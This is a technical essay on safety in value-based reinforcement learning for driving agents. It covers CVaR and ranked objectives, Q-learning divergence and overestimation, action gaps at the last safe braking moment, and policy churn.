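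A discount factor close to 1 has drawbacks too. Waiting barely reduces the discounted reward, so an agent rewarded only for crossing has little incentive to cross soon. Learning also becomes harder, because each estimate depends on more of the network's later estimates. For a trip with a definite end, Knox and colleagues would leave discounting out of the task definition and treat it as an aid to training. In practice the agent learns to maximise the discounted reward, so its designer needs to check the break-even with the discount included.

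### Training on the worst outcomes

The cautious quantile network used the original rewards and the original discount factor. It differed in maximising the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average outcome over a chosen worst fraction of cases. For an action a in state s, with possible returns Z(s, a), Hoel and colleagues define it as

CVaR_α(Z(s, a)) = E[ Z_τ(s, a) ], with τ drawn uniformly between 0 and α

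Here Z_τ is the return at quantile τ, the level that a fraction τ of the outcomes fall below. At τ = 0.1, one outcome in ten is worse than Z_τ. CVaR averages the returns over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 0.5 it averages only the worst half, and with α = 1 it is the ordinary average, so the agent maximises Q-values as before.

The network takes τ as an extra input and outputs the corresponding return for each action. To choose an action during training, the program draws 32 values of τ between 0 and α, averages the resulting returns for each action and takes the action with the highest average.

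The break-even calculation explains why this changed the truck's behaviour. The criterion counts only the worst half of outcomes, and all the collisions fall in that half, so an overall collision rate of 10.8% becomes 21.6%. This halves the break-even collision rate from about 17% to 8.6%, or from 11% to 5.7% with the near-miss penalty, and driving past the blind corner at full speed is no longer optimal. The calculation is approximate, because the agent applies the criterion afresh at every step. The crossing took about 50% longer as a result. In denser traffic, too, a smaller α gave fewer collisions and longer crossings.

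CVaR keeps the rewards at a manageable size, which is an advantage over a huge penalty, but it does not solve the shortage of rare events. With the truck's original rewards, a break-even probability of one in a million would require an α of about 0.000006. The network would have to learn what happens in the worst six cases out of a million from hardly any examples.

The choice of α also has to come before training. Bernhard and colleagues trained a quantile network to maximise the average return, lowered α afterwards and reported fewer collisions at an intersection. Hoel and colleagues object that this can produce arbitrary decisions. In their example, an agent can stop with a return of 0, or go on and choose between a gamble with a high average return and a certain return of 1. An agent trained to be cautious goes on and takes the 1. An agent trained to maximise the average would go on and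 gamble, so its estimate for going on includes the gamble's bad outcomes. Lowering α after training makes this agent stop for 0 to avoid a gamble that it would no longer take. A driving agent could hang back from a junction for the same reason, even though it could still stop safely later.

### Ranking safety above speed

Under both penalties and CVaR, a large enough time saving can still outweigh a collision. Ranked objectives are meant to prevent this trade-off. The agent compares actions on safety first and considers speed only among those that are equally safe. According to *LPPG-RL* (2025), which develops ranked objectives for policy gradients, setting extreme weights by hand is a poor substitute because it takes a great deal of searching and does not guarantee that the higher priority holds.

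A strict ranking is hard to use with learned values, which are noisy. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, point out that a negligible gain in clearance could then outweigh a large gain in progress, and the car might never move. They built a quantile network that treats small differences as ties. Its objectives, in order, are safety (no collisions and no leaving the road), risk (keeping clear of other vehicles), lane keeping, progress and comfort. The network has a separate output for each, and it chooses an action as follows:

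1. For the objective at the top, it puts the estimated returns of all actions on a common scale and notes the best return that any action offers at each quantile. Together these form an ideal distribution.
2. It scores each action by how close its own distribution lies to the ideal.
3. If one action's score beats another's by more than a set tolerance, the worse action drops out. Otherwise the two count as equal.
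4. The surviving actions go on to the next objective, which can decide between equals but cannot overturn an earlier decision.
5. After the last objective, the agent picks at random from whatever is left.

Training can also use the ranking. The maximum in the Bellman target then covers only the actions that the ranking allows, so the value of making progress does not include progress gained through unsafe driving.

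Abouelazm and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, at intersections without traffic lights that the agents had not seen in training. They trained each type of agent three times and compared it with an ordinary quantile network that maximised a weighted sum of the same objectives. In the table, density is the number of active vehicles as a share of the maximum, and the percentages are collision rates.

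| Agent | Density 0.5 | Density 0.75 | Density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 24.8% | 47.2% | 53.8% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.4 | 21.7% | 40.3% | 51.2% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.2 | 17.5% | 31.4% | 35.3% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.2, ranking not used in training | 13.6% | 27.7% | 33.5% |
| Ranked by CVaR, tolerance 0.4 | 44.8% | 69.2% | 73.8% |

Ranking clearly helped, but much of the benefit depended on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.4, the improvement over the weighted sum was small compared with the variation between runs. With a tolerance of 0.2, the collision rate in the densest traffic fell by about a third, and the success rate rose from 43.4% to 63.7%.

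Abouelazm and colleagues prefer the version that also used the ranking in training, because it completed at least as many trips and left the road less often. The version trained without the ranking had fewer collisions at every density, but between 3% and 5% of its runs ended without a success, a collision or a departure from the road, so it probably avoided some crashes by failing to get across. Someone who also puts safety first, but cares most about collisions, might well prefer that version.

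The poor result for CVaR is compatible with the truck experiment, which used CVaR differently. Abouelazm and colleagues used it to replace the comparison with the ideal distribution at each level of the ranking, and they think reducing each distribution to one number made the comparisons less reliable. The truck's agent used CVaR to maximise a single reward in a much simpler simulation, with exact positions and speeds as input instead of camera and laser data.

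The tolerance also trades safety against speed. The agent ignores any safety difference smaller than the tolerance and chooses by progress instead. Because the program rescales the returns before comparing them, a tolerance of 0.2 does not correspond to any fixed probability of a collision. Designers can calculate the break-even risk for a weighted reward, but with this method they can find out how much risk the agent accepts only by testing it.

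Yang and colleagues set a limit on each cost instead of the tolerance that Abouelazm and colleagues use. Their method first reduces the expected cost of crashes, then that of speeding, and finally increases the reward. During the reward stage, a penalty weight grows automatically whenever a cost exceeds its limit. In their MetaDrive tests, the method kept both costs within their limits, which the fixed weights had failed to do. The designer still has to decide how much crashing the limit allows, and the stored data must contain enough examples of safe driving.

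In CARLA, the agents with ranked objectives still crashed in 14% to 35% of runs at the tighter tolerance, although avoiding collisions had the highest priority. Some of these crashes may have been unavoidable, and the intersections were new to the agents. But a ranking also relies on estimated values, so if the network overestimates how safe it is to pull out, ranking safety first will not stop the agent from pulling out.

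## How training makes the value estimates wrong

Even with a well-chosen reward, a value-based agent can learn the wrong Q-values, because most of each training target comes from the network's own estimates. In some conditions the updates enlarge errors instead of shrinking them, and the estimates diverge, growing far beyond any reward the agent could earn. Training can also cause overestimation, because the maximum in the target tends to select actions whose estimated values are too high. Researchers have studied both problems mainly through small mathematical examples and Atari games. Driving agents use the same update rule, so the mechanisms apply to them, but the percentages measured on Atari may not.

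### Divergence with two states

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains divergence with a classic example that has two states, the first leading to the second. The estimated value of each state is a weight w times a fixed feature, which is 1 for the first state and 2 for the second, so the estimates are w and 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is 0.

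Suppose training updates only the first state. Its target is γ × 2w and its current estimate is w, so with a step size of η the update is

w ← w + η(2γw − w) = w × [1 + η(2γ − 1)]

When the discount factor γ is above 0.5, the bracket is greater than 1 and every update moves the weight further from zero. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, each update multiplies the weight by 1.09, so it doubles in about eight updates and grows more than 5,000-fold in a hundred.

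Each update moves the first state's estimate towards its target. But the same weight also sets the second state's estimate, so the target moves away nearly twice as fast as the estimate approaches it.

Updates to the second state would correct this. If that state nearly always leads back to itself, each update there multiplies the weight by about 1 − 4η(1 − γ), or 0.98. At this discount factor, training on both states equally often is not enough, but five updates to the second state more than cancel one to the first. An agent that trained on each state as often as it met it would make far more than five for each update to the first state, and the weight would shrink to zero.

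The example diverges because it combines bootstrapping, function approximation (one set of weights serves many states, so changing one estimate changes others) and off-policy data (data that don't match what the policy being learned would encounter). Sutton and Barto named this combination the deadly triad.

DQN combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. The truck's replay buffer holds the last 500,000 steps, so some records come from a policy that is 25 target-network refreshes old. If the current policy often reaches a situation that older policies rarely reached, the value estimate for that situation changes mostly through updates for similar situations.

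### Divergence in deep networks

Neural networks have many learnable parameters, which can allow their value estimates to recover after growing too large. When van Hasselt and colleagues added one more learnable parameter to the two-state example, the estimates rose sharply and then returned to zero.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad" tested whether value estimates diverge in practice by training 336 variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, three times each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in magnitude. The paper uses the term "soft divergence" for estimates beyond that limit.

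No run diverged without limit. Estimates often passed a million, but they typically fell back below 100 later. Plain Q-learning, which here means DQN without a frozen target network, soft-diverged in 61% of runs. The rate depended heavily on the other settings:

| Setting varied | Method | Change in setting | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of real reward before bootstrapping | Plain Q-learning | 1 to 10 | 94% to 21% |
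| Network size | Plain Q-learning | small to large | 53% to 67% |
| Prioritised replay | Plain Q-learning | none to strong | 52% to 77% |
| Prioritised replay | Double DQN | none to strong | 2% to 23% |

Runs with unrealistic value estimates usually scored worse, but some with estimates of around 1,000 still played reasonably well because the ranking of the actions was still roughly correct. Larger networks were less stable under plain Q-learning but still scored best, so shrinking the network is a poor remedy.

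Collisions are rare in driving but tend to produce large prediction errors, so strong prioritised replay would train the network on more of them. It would also move the training data further from what the agent actually encounters. On Atari, the strongest settings raised the value estimates and lowered the scores. A standard correction gives less weight to records that the program draws more often. Without it, soft divergence was up to 10% more common.

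Anyone training a driving agent can run the same check on its estimates, preferably with a tighter limit. For the truck, the general formula gives a limit of 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200, but the truck can earn its reward of 10 only once, so any Q-value estimate above 10 must be wrong. The check takes very little computation, but it would miss an estimate of 9 where the true value is 6.

### When an update is sure to reduce the error

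In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) derived a condition that rules out divergence when the estimates are linear in the weights. Under this condition, the average update is a contraction, meaning it brings any two sets of Q-values closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Repeating it therefore leads to a single set of Q-values, Q∗.

Let i and j stand for pairs of a state and an action. Let ρ_i be the share of the training data that comes from pair i, and K_ij the strength with which an update to pair j moves the estimate for pair i. The update is a contraction if, for every i,

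η K_ii ρ_i < 1

(1 + γ) × Σ |K_ij| ρ_j < (1 − γ) × K_ii ρ_i, with the sum over all j other than i

(Achiam and colleagues print the second line with ≤, but equality guarantees only that errors do not grow.)

The first line limits the step size. The second requires the effect of a pair's own data to outweigh the combined spillover from all other pairs by a factor of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ). That factor is 39 at a discount factor of 0.95 and 199 at 0.99, about five times as large. Raising the discount factor made the truck's best policy more cautious, but it also makes this condition harder to meet.

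Hardly any useful network would meet this condition, which Achiam and colleagues call extremely restrictive. A network that fails it does not necessarily diverge. The two-state example fails it for every mix of data, including the mixes for which the weight goes to zero. In a neural network, K also changes with every update, so the condition is only a guide to what makes divergence more likely: large steps, estimates that are too closely tied together, and missing data.

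The last two reinforce each other. Suppose the truck's policy stopped choosing "go" with a car two seconds away so long ago that the buffer no longer contains any case of it. Training on successful crossings with a car six seconds away may raise the estimate for "go" in both situations. The buffer has no record that would lower the two-second estimate again, and bootstrapping passes the error on to earlier states. In a simulator the agent may eventually try the manoeuvre, crash and correct the estimate, but an agent that learns only from stored data cannot.

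### A guarantee for linear Q-learning

In 2024 Meyn proved that the right kind of exploration keeps the weights bounded in Q-learning with linear estimates. Researchers had long believed that the weights could diverge without changes to the algorithm. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) then gave the first rate at which the average squared size of the weights approaches a bounded range. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2026) proved the stronger result that, with probability 1, the weights themselves approach a ball around zero at a known rate.

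The 2026 theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, no redundant features, and an environment in which random behaviour can get from any state to any other without falling into a fixed cycle. The step size must shrink over time, for example in proportion to 1/t^ν with ν above 2/3 and at most 1.

The most important assumption is about how the agent explores. It must take a uniformly random action with some small probability, and the rest of the time draw an action from a softmax, which gives higher-valued actions a higher probability. An ordinary softmax becomes greedier as the weights grow, and the agent then exploits its own errors. The theorem's softmax divides the values by the size of the weights once that size exceeds 1, so the agent keeps exploring however large the weights become.

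The guaranteed rate is slow. With ν = 0.9, the distance to the ball shrinks roughly as 1/t^0.175, so a tenfold reduction could take half a million times as many updates. The theorem does not specify how large the ball is, and the weights may keep moving inside it forever, so the greedy action may keep changing too.

This guarantee does not apply to the truck's agent, which estimates values with a nonlinear network and learns from a replay buffer. When it isn't acting at random, the agent also always takes the highest-valued action, so a small change in the estimates can abruptly change its choice, which the softmax avoids. The theorem does show that, contrary to a common belief, the deadly triad does not always make learning diverge. It also suggests that how an agent explores deserves as much attention as its network.

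### Why the maximum overestimates

Value estimates can stay within plausible limits and still be too high. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed how taking the maximum over actions in the target causes this overestimation, even when the errors in the individual estimates average zero.

Suppose n actions in the next state all have the same true value q. The network's estimate for each is q plus an independent error, equally likely to be anywhere between −e and e. The bias then follows in four steps:

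1. Rescale each error to run from 0 to 1 by adding e and dividing by 2e.
2. The largest of n independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 is below x with probability xⁿ, which gives it an average of n/(n + 1).
3. Converted back to the original scale, the largest error averages 2e × n/(n + 1) − e = e(n − 1)/(n + 1).
4. The target multiplies the next state's value by γ, so its bias is γe(n − 1)/(n + 1).

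With γ = 0.95, the bias is 0.475e for the truck's three actions and 0.76e for nine, so a finer choice of actions increases the bias. The agent that Xie and Liu trained chooses among nine accelerations that each last a quarter of a second. These will often have nearly equal values, which is when the bias is largest. If the best action's value exceeds every other's by more than 2e, the error ranges do not overlap and the bias disappears.

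The highest value estimate can be too high even when the errors are not independent or evenly spread. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that if the estimates for n equally good actions have errors that sum to zero, with an average square of C, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(n − 1)). For three actions with a root-mean-square error of 0.5, that is at least 0.35.

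Bootstrapping then adds these biases together. The last step before a crossing or collision has no bias of this kind, because its target is the reward alone. One step earlier the bias is γc, where c = e(n − 1)/(n + 1). The next target back includes that bias and adds its own, so after k steps the total is

c × (γ + γ² + … + γᵏ)

| Bootstrapped steps (γ = 0.95) | Bias with 3 actions | Bias with 9 actions |
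|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48e | 0.76e |
| 10 | 3.8e | 6.1e |
| 20 | 6.1e | 9.8e |
| No limit | 9.5e | 15.2e |

These are worst cases because they assume that all actions are equally good in every state along the way, but they show how small errors can add up to a large one. If the truck's value estimates can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, the bias twenty steps before the end can reach 0.61, compared with a true value of 3.6 for a crossing that is certain to succeed.

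In tests by van Hasselt and colleagues (2015), DQN overestimated its values in all 49 Atari games. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the scores fell when the estimates began to rise sharply. In Pong, DQN played optimally despite a slight overestimate.

### Which errors change the driving

An agent can play Pong well with inaccurate value estimates because it only compares actions. If the network overestimates every action in every state by 2, the greedy policy stays the same. Suppose the true values in a state are 3.1 for "stop", 4.0 for "cruise" and 4.6 for "go". Adding 2 to all three leaves "go" highest, but overestimating only "cruise" by 0.7 raises it to 4.7 and puts it first. The choice changes when the error on a worse action exceeds the error on the best action by more than the gap between their true values.

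Such differences can arise even if the network treats all the actions in a state alike, because different actions lead to different next states. Suppose the truck has stopped at the line and a car is coming. "Stop" and "cruise" both keep the truck standing, so they tie, and "go" is much worse. Taking the maximum over two tied actions adds a bias of 0.95 × e/3, or about 0.32e, to the value of waiting. If the truck had already pulled out and only "go" could clear the car's path in time, there would be no tie and no such bias, so overestimation favours waiting here. It can also favour braking later. If the truck is still rolling towards the junction and has three equally good actions, the bias is 0.475e, which is more than it would be after stopping. Overestimation therefore doesn't make an agent consistently reckless or consistently timid.

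Thrun and Schwartz also calculated when overestimation destroys the incentive to reach a goal. In normal circumstances discounting makes a state close to the goal worth more than one further away. If every step adds the full bias c, and reaching the goal is worth G, this order reverses once

γ > 1/(1 + c/G)

For the truck, with G = 10, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, the order reverses when e exceeds about 1.05. With a discount factor of 0.99, it reverses when e exceeds only 0.20, or 2% of the reward for crossing. A truck with larger errors could wait at an empty junction because it estimates a higher value for crossing later than for crossing now. This calculation also assumes the maximum bias at every step.

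Thrun and Schwartz saw a similar failure in a simulated robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. The robot had five actions and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. Even their most successful learning method failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. In one of the less successful networks, the estimates were often too high by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1.

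Researchers measure overestimation by comparing the value estimates with the discounted rewards that the agent then collects in test episodes. This is easy in a driving simulator, but it checks the estimates only for actions that the agent takes. A network could estimate these values accurately and still be badly wrong about a braking manoeuvre that the agent never chooses.

### What the standard remedies repair

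**Target networks.** Computing targets with a frozen copy of the network slows divergence but does not remove its cause. In the two-state example with updates to the first state only, the weight now moves towards 2γ times its frozen value and stops there until the next refresh. At γ = 0.95, it can grow by a factor of 1.9 per refresh instead of doubling every eight updates. With a refresh every 20,000 steps, this growth is far slower, but the weight would still become enormous over the truck's 150 refreshes. The frozen network's estimates also contain errors, so taking their maximum still overestimates the value.

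**Double DQN.** The frozen copy is an earlier version of the current network, so their errors are partly shared. If the errors were independent, the copy would fairly value an action that the current network overvalued, and the bias for tied actions would vanish. If on average 80% of each action's error is common to both, 80% of the bias remains. Immediately after a refresh, the two networks are identical and double DQN is the same as ordinary Q-learning. Partly for this reason, Van Hasselt and colleagues (2015) refreshed the copy a third as often in a tuned version.

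Double DQN still raised the median score across the 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. The score rose from 233% to 617% in Road Runner but fell from 63% to 21% in Centipede. One possible reason for the uneven results is that the correction can go too far. Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* had already shown that using separate estimates to choose and value an action sometimes underestimates the best value. This happens when the action chosen using the first estimate is inferior and the second estimate gives its correct value.

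The 2018 experiments help to separate the two benefits of double DQN, which are reduced overestimation and target values that come from a frozen copy of the network. One variant reversed the roles, using the frozen copy to select the action and the current network to value it. This reduces overestimation but lets the target move with every update. The variant soft-diverged in 33% of runs, compared with 61% for plain Q-learning and about 10% for double DQN, so both benefits seem to matter.

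*Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) separates choosing actions from valuing them more completely than double DQN does. It trains two sets of Q-values, each on its own random batches, and uses each to value the actions that the other chooses. The two sets share most of one network, so training was only 11% slower than with double DQN. The method overestimated less and scored higher in 47 of 57 Atari games. It is a sensible candidate for driving agents that overestimate, though these results come only from games.

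**Dueling networks.** A dueling network changes how the estimates are represented and leaves the learning rule as it was. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute each Q-value as

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − the average of A(s, ·) over all actions

V is the value of the state, and A is the advantage of an action. Every record helps to train V, whichever action the agent took. An error in V shifts the estimated values of all actions in that state equally, so it does not affect which action the agent chooses there. It can still affect the choice one step earlier, through bootstrapping.

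Wang and colleagues tested the dueling network in a small maze where they could calculate the true values. It learned faster than an ordinary network when there were 10 or 20 actions, most of which did nothing, and about equally fast when there were five. Driving agents with three actions are therefore unlikely to gain much from this effect. Combining a dueling network with double DQN does not by itself make training stable, because the combined method still takes a maximum over estimated values and learns from off-policy data.

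**Multi-step returns.** The target can include the real rewards from several steps before it uses an estimate:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k + γᵏ · max Q

Multi-step targets add up several real rewards before using an estimate, which reduces the estimate's weight and the number of times the maximum can add bias. If each maximum adds a bias of c and the discount factor γ is 0.95, the accumulated bias is at most 19c with one-step targets, 6c with three steps and 1.5c with ten. Thrun and Schwartz suggested using more real rewards for this reason, and in the 2018 experiments longer returns led to fewer soft divergences and better scores.

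The drawback is that those rewards depend on what the agent did at the time. If the truck explores with 5% random actions, about a quarter of its ten-step records will contain a later action that the greedy policy would not have taken, even if its policy never changes. If that action causes a crash, the crash lowers the target for an earlier decision that may have been safe. Records from older policies make the mismatch worse. Ten steps also last ten seconds for the truck, long enough for traffic to add a lot of noise. Three or five steps seem a more reasonable first choice, but this would need testing on the driving task.

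### Controlled bootstrapping

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another source of inflated values, which it calls a self-reinforcing trap. Suppose an action earns a positive reward and leads to a state that looks much like the last one. Raising the action's value in the first state also raises it in the second. The same action then tends to have the highest value in the second state, which raises the target further. If this repeats, the estimate approaches r/(1 − γ), as though the agent would receive the reward r at every step for ever.

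The truck largely avoids this problem because its only positive reward comes when the episode ends and there is no next state to value. The problem is more likely for an agent that earns 1 point per step for driving fast. At a discount factor of 0.95, its value estimate could rise to 20, which would be correct on an endless empty road but far too high just behind a slow lorry.

Chen and colleagues combined several remedies. They trained a group of networks in which one chooses the next action and another estimates its value, and capped the targets using returns the agent had actually obtained. After a positive reward, they barred the target from using the same action again. They also reset layers of the network in which a few weights had become much larger than the rest.

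On 26 Atari games with only 100,000 steps of experience each, the full method reached a median score of 1.045, where 1 is human level. The strongest competitor, BBF, had a lower median of 0.917 but a higher mean of 2.247, compared with 1.799 for the full method. On unfamiliar levels of the Procgen games, the method averaged 0.40 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.33 for proximal policy optimisation.

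These results support the combination more than the explanation. Removing the ban on repeated actions clearly hurt performance in only one of the four games Chen and colleagues tested, and in some of the others performance was as good or slightly better. The ban also looks unsuitable for much highway driving, where the best action after holding a steady speed is usually to keep holding it. The target would then be based on the second-best action and would undervalue steady driving. Capping the targets and separating choice from valuation seem safer to borrow, since neither penalises repeated actions.

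## How small value errors change decisions in dangerous moments

Whether a value error changes a greedy agent's choice depends on the action gap, the difference in value between the best and the second-best action in a state. If every estimate can be off by up to e in either direction, the agent can pick a wrong action only where the gap is smaller than 2e. For two actions with independent errors spread evenly over that range, and a gap g of at most 2e, the probability of a wrong choice is

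½ × (1 − g/2e)²

The probability of a wrong choice is 50% when the two actions' values are tied, 12.5% when the gap between them is e, and zero when it is 2e. A single wrong choice reduces the expected return only by the gap, as long as the agent acts correctly from then on. Mistakes are therefore most likely where they do the least harm. In traffic, however, a series of minor mistakes can lead to a very serious one.

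### Braking at the last safe moment

Suppose the truck drives at 15 metres per second towards a stationary car, and the agent chooses ten times a second whether to brake at 3 metres per second squared or hold its speed. As before, the truck needs 37.5 metres to stop, and each 0.1-second step without braking brings it 1.5 metres closer to the car.

| Distance to the car | Brake now | Hold speed for 0.1 s, then brake |
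|---|---|---|
| 45.0 m | stops 7.5 m short | stops 6.0 m short |
| 39.0 m | stops 1.5 m short | stops with no room to spare |
| 37.5 m | stops with no room to spare | hits the car at 3.0 m/s |
| 36.0 m | hits the car at 3.0 m/s | hits the car at 4.2 m/s |

Suppose a safe stop is worth 5, because the road later clears and the truck gets across, and a collision is worth −10. With a discount factor of 0.95 per second, a delay of one 0.1-second step changes a value of 5 by only 0.026, so down to 39 metres, braking now and braking one step later differ in value by at most 0.026. At 37.5 metres, braking is still worth 5, but holding speed leads to a collision 4.1 seconds later, worth about −8.1, so the gap is 13.1, about 500 times larger. One step later, the truck can no longer avoid the car, and the gap is small again because the penalty is the same for a collision at 3 metres per second as for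 any other.

A network that had learned this jump with errors of up to 0.1 would often get the unimportant decisions wrong but never the important one. But delaying braking at 45 metres is harmless only if the truck still brakes in time. The network's inputs are nearly identical for states 1.5 metres apart, so an error that favours holding speed in one state probably favours it in the next. The truck can use up its whole margin in five steps that each lose almost no value.

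The decision then depends on the value estimates at 37.5 metres. A network trained on few examples near that point is likely to turn the sudden drop in value into a slope. If it spreads the drop evenly over 15 metres, holding speed for one step lowers the estimated value by only a tenth of the full drop. The estimated gap between the two actions at the last safe moment shrinks from 13.1 to 1.3, and errors of 0.7 in opposite directions could reverse the choice.

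### Deciding more often

With one-second steps, the truck would already have to brake at 45 metres, because holding speed for another step would leave it only 30, too short a distance for braking to work. Whatever the step length, there is exactly one decision during the approach when braking still works but holding speed until the next decision does not. Making ten decisions a second instead of one means ten times as many other decisions that hardly matter.

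Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved a general version of this result. If the agent holds an action a for a time δt, the action's value is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) · δt + γ^δt · V(s′)

where r is now a rate of reward and V(s′) is the value of the next state. In a short step the vehicle cannot move far, so s′ differs from s by an amount proportional to δt. If values change smoothly from state to state, V(s′) also differs from V(s) by an amount proportional to δt. Every action thus has the value V(s) plus a small term that shrinks with the step. Halving the step roughly halves the action gap, but the network's approximation error does not shrink with it. With short enough steps, the errors determine the ranking. Adjusting the discount factor to keep the horizon the same in seconds does not prevent this.

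The proof does not cover places where the value jumps. Tallec and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that in some states can swing straight up and in others must first swing back to gain momentum. At the boundary between the two cases, the choice of action makes a large difference even in a tiny step. The truck's last safe moment is the same kind of boundary. Shorter steps leave its gap at about 13 but confine it to a shorter stretch of road, which the network may miss.

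Exploration also weakens as steps get shorter, because actions chosen at random at every step average out. A truck needs several seconds of "go" to cross a junction, so it learns little about crossing from a random "go" that lasts a tenth of a second.

As a remedy, Tallec and colleagues propose deep advantage updating, which learns V(s) and the advantage of each action per unit of time separately, then combines them as Q = V + δt · A. A dueling network makes a similar split but does not rescale the advantage, so it still depends on the step length. Deep advantage updating worked well across different step lengths on three simulated control tasks but not clearly on a fourth, Half-Cheetah, possibly because values also jump there. DDPG, an actor-critic method that relies on Q-values, performed worse with shorter steps on two tasks.

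Learning the whole distribution of returns, rather than just the average, has limited benefit. Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024), in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, proved that differences between the actions' return distributions also vanish as time steps get shorter, though they can shrink more slowly, in proportion to the square root of the step length (√δt). Going from one decision a second to ten would then shrink the difference between distributions about threefold and the difference between averages tenfold. An agent that still ranks actions by their average return gains nothing from this slower shrinkage.

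A designer can also have the agent decide less often, but the agent then reacts more slowly. If a car appears just after a decision, the truck may travel 15 metres before its next one when decisions are one second apart, compared with 1.5 metres when they are a tenth of a second apart.

### Measuring how critical a state is

A safety-critical state is one in which some available actions lead to a collision and others avoid it. With ten decisions a second, the truck is in such a state at 37.5 metres. At 45 metres both actions are still safe, and at 36 metres neither is. Researchers often look for these states by measuring how far apart the Q-values are:

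C(s) = the variance of Q(s, a) over all actions a

In the braking example, C is about 43 at 37.5 metres and below 0.001 at 45 metres. A high variance does not always mean a large action gap. If two actions are equally safe and a third is disastrous, the variance is high but the gap is zero, and confusing the two safe actions does no harm.

Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tracked this variance while DQN agents trained. They used a maze with a narrow passage between two cliffs, and a highway simulator in which the agent could change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing. They built four tight highway situations by hand and measured the variance in each at regular intervals. They trained five agents with a fixed schedule for reducing random exploration, and five with an adaptive schedule that reduced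 it only when the average reward improved.

On the highway with the fixed schedule, the variance rose until about episode 1,000 and then fell in all four situations, while the reward kept improving. The adaptive schedule preserved the variance in three of the four. Agents trained on the two schedules ended with similar rewards, so you could not detect this difference from the reward curve alone. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues call the decline "unlearning" of criticality and attribute it to a lack of varied experience.

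The evidence for that explanation is mixed. In the maze, both kinds of agent visited the narrow passage about 6,000 times. The agents that lost the variance chose more evenly among the actions there, including those that led over the cliff. If experience of mistakes were all that mattered, these agents should have remembered the danger better.

A fall in variance can also be correct, because a better driver can recover from more mistakes, which makes a poor first action less harmful. This could explain some of the decline on the highway, but hardly any of it in the maze, where going over the cliff ends the episode. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues warn that high variance may reflect uncertain estimates instead of danger. The measure comes from the network whose errors it is supposed to expose, so it works better as a warning sign than as proof of safety. A more direct check is to restore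 the state in a simulator, force each action in turn, let the agent continue and count the collisions.

### Policy churn

Training can change the greedy action in many states at once. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how fast this happens in two value-based agents, double DQN and a variant of the larger agent R2D2, on 15 Atari games with three random seeds each. It compared the current network with the target network when the target network was exactly one update behind, and counted the states from the replay buffer where their greedy actions differed.

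A single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for double DQN and 6% for R2D2. At a rate of 10%, ten million updates would change the action in each state a million times on average. Before publishing, Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change 10% of greedy actions. The median guess was 1,000, but they had measured about one. Late in training on Pong, when the agent's performance had stopped changing, each update still changed about 5% of greedy actions.

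They then tested several possible causes:

| Possible cause | Test | Effect on churn |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable actions | Offer all 18 Atari actions in every game | Little change |
| Small action gaps | Lower the values of worse actions to widen the gaps | Much less churn |
| Changing training data | Train on data from one fixed, capable policy | Little change |
| Moving targets | Replace bootstrapped targets with actual returns | Little change |
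| Deep network | Freeze layers until the trainable part is linear | Far less churn |

Schaul and colleagues conclude that policy churn probably requires both noisy updates and a deep network in which every update can affect every state. Since churn persists without bootstrapping, more accurate targets alone are unlikely to stop it.

Churn also helps the agent explore. In many of the games, the agent learned well with no random actions after the initial phase because the changing policy supplied enough variety. When Schaul and colleagues removed both the random actions and most of the churn in the agent's behaviour, performance collapsed in most games. An agent that acted with a copy of the network refreshed about every 1,000 updates had much less churn but kept most of the benefit. Churn tends to lead the agent to try actions with nearly the highest value, so in driving it may cause fewer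 pointless crashes than random exploration.

### Freezing and retraining a network

Policy churn ends when training stops, because a frozen network always produces the same action for the same input. The danger is that developers may freeze a version that chooses the wrong action in some situations, and the same can happen after each retraining.

On Pong, stopping one update later would have produced a policy that acted differently in about 5% of states. Most such changes are probably harmless, since the agent kept playing just as well. In the braking example, too, churn should mostly affect the decisions with tiny gaps, if the network has learned the jump at the last safe moment. But the Atari figures do not separate harmless states from dangerous ones. Before freezing a driving agent, developers can save several versions from the end of training, run them all on the same safety-critical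 states and count how often they disagree. Choosing a version by its results in separate test episodes also helps. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this beat keeping the last version in about 66% of comparisons, though they tested an actor-critic method on simulated control tasks.

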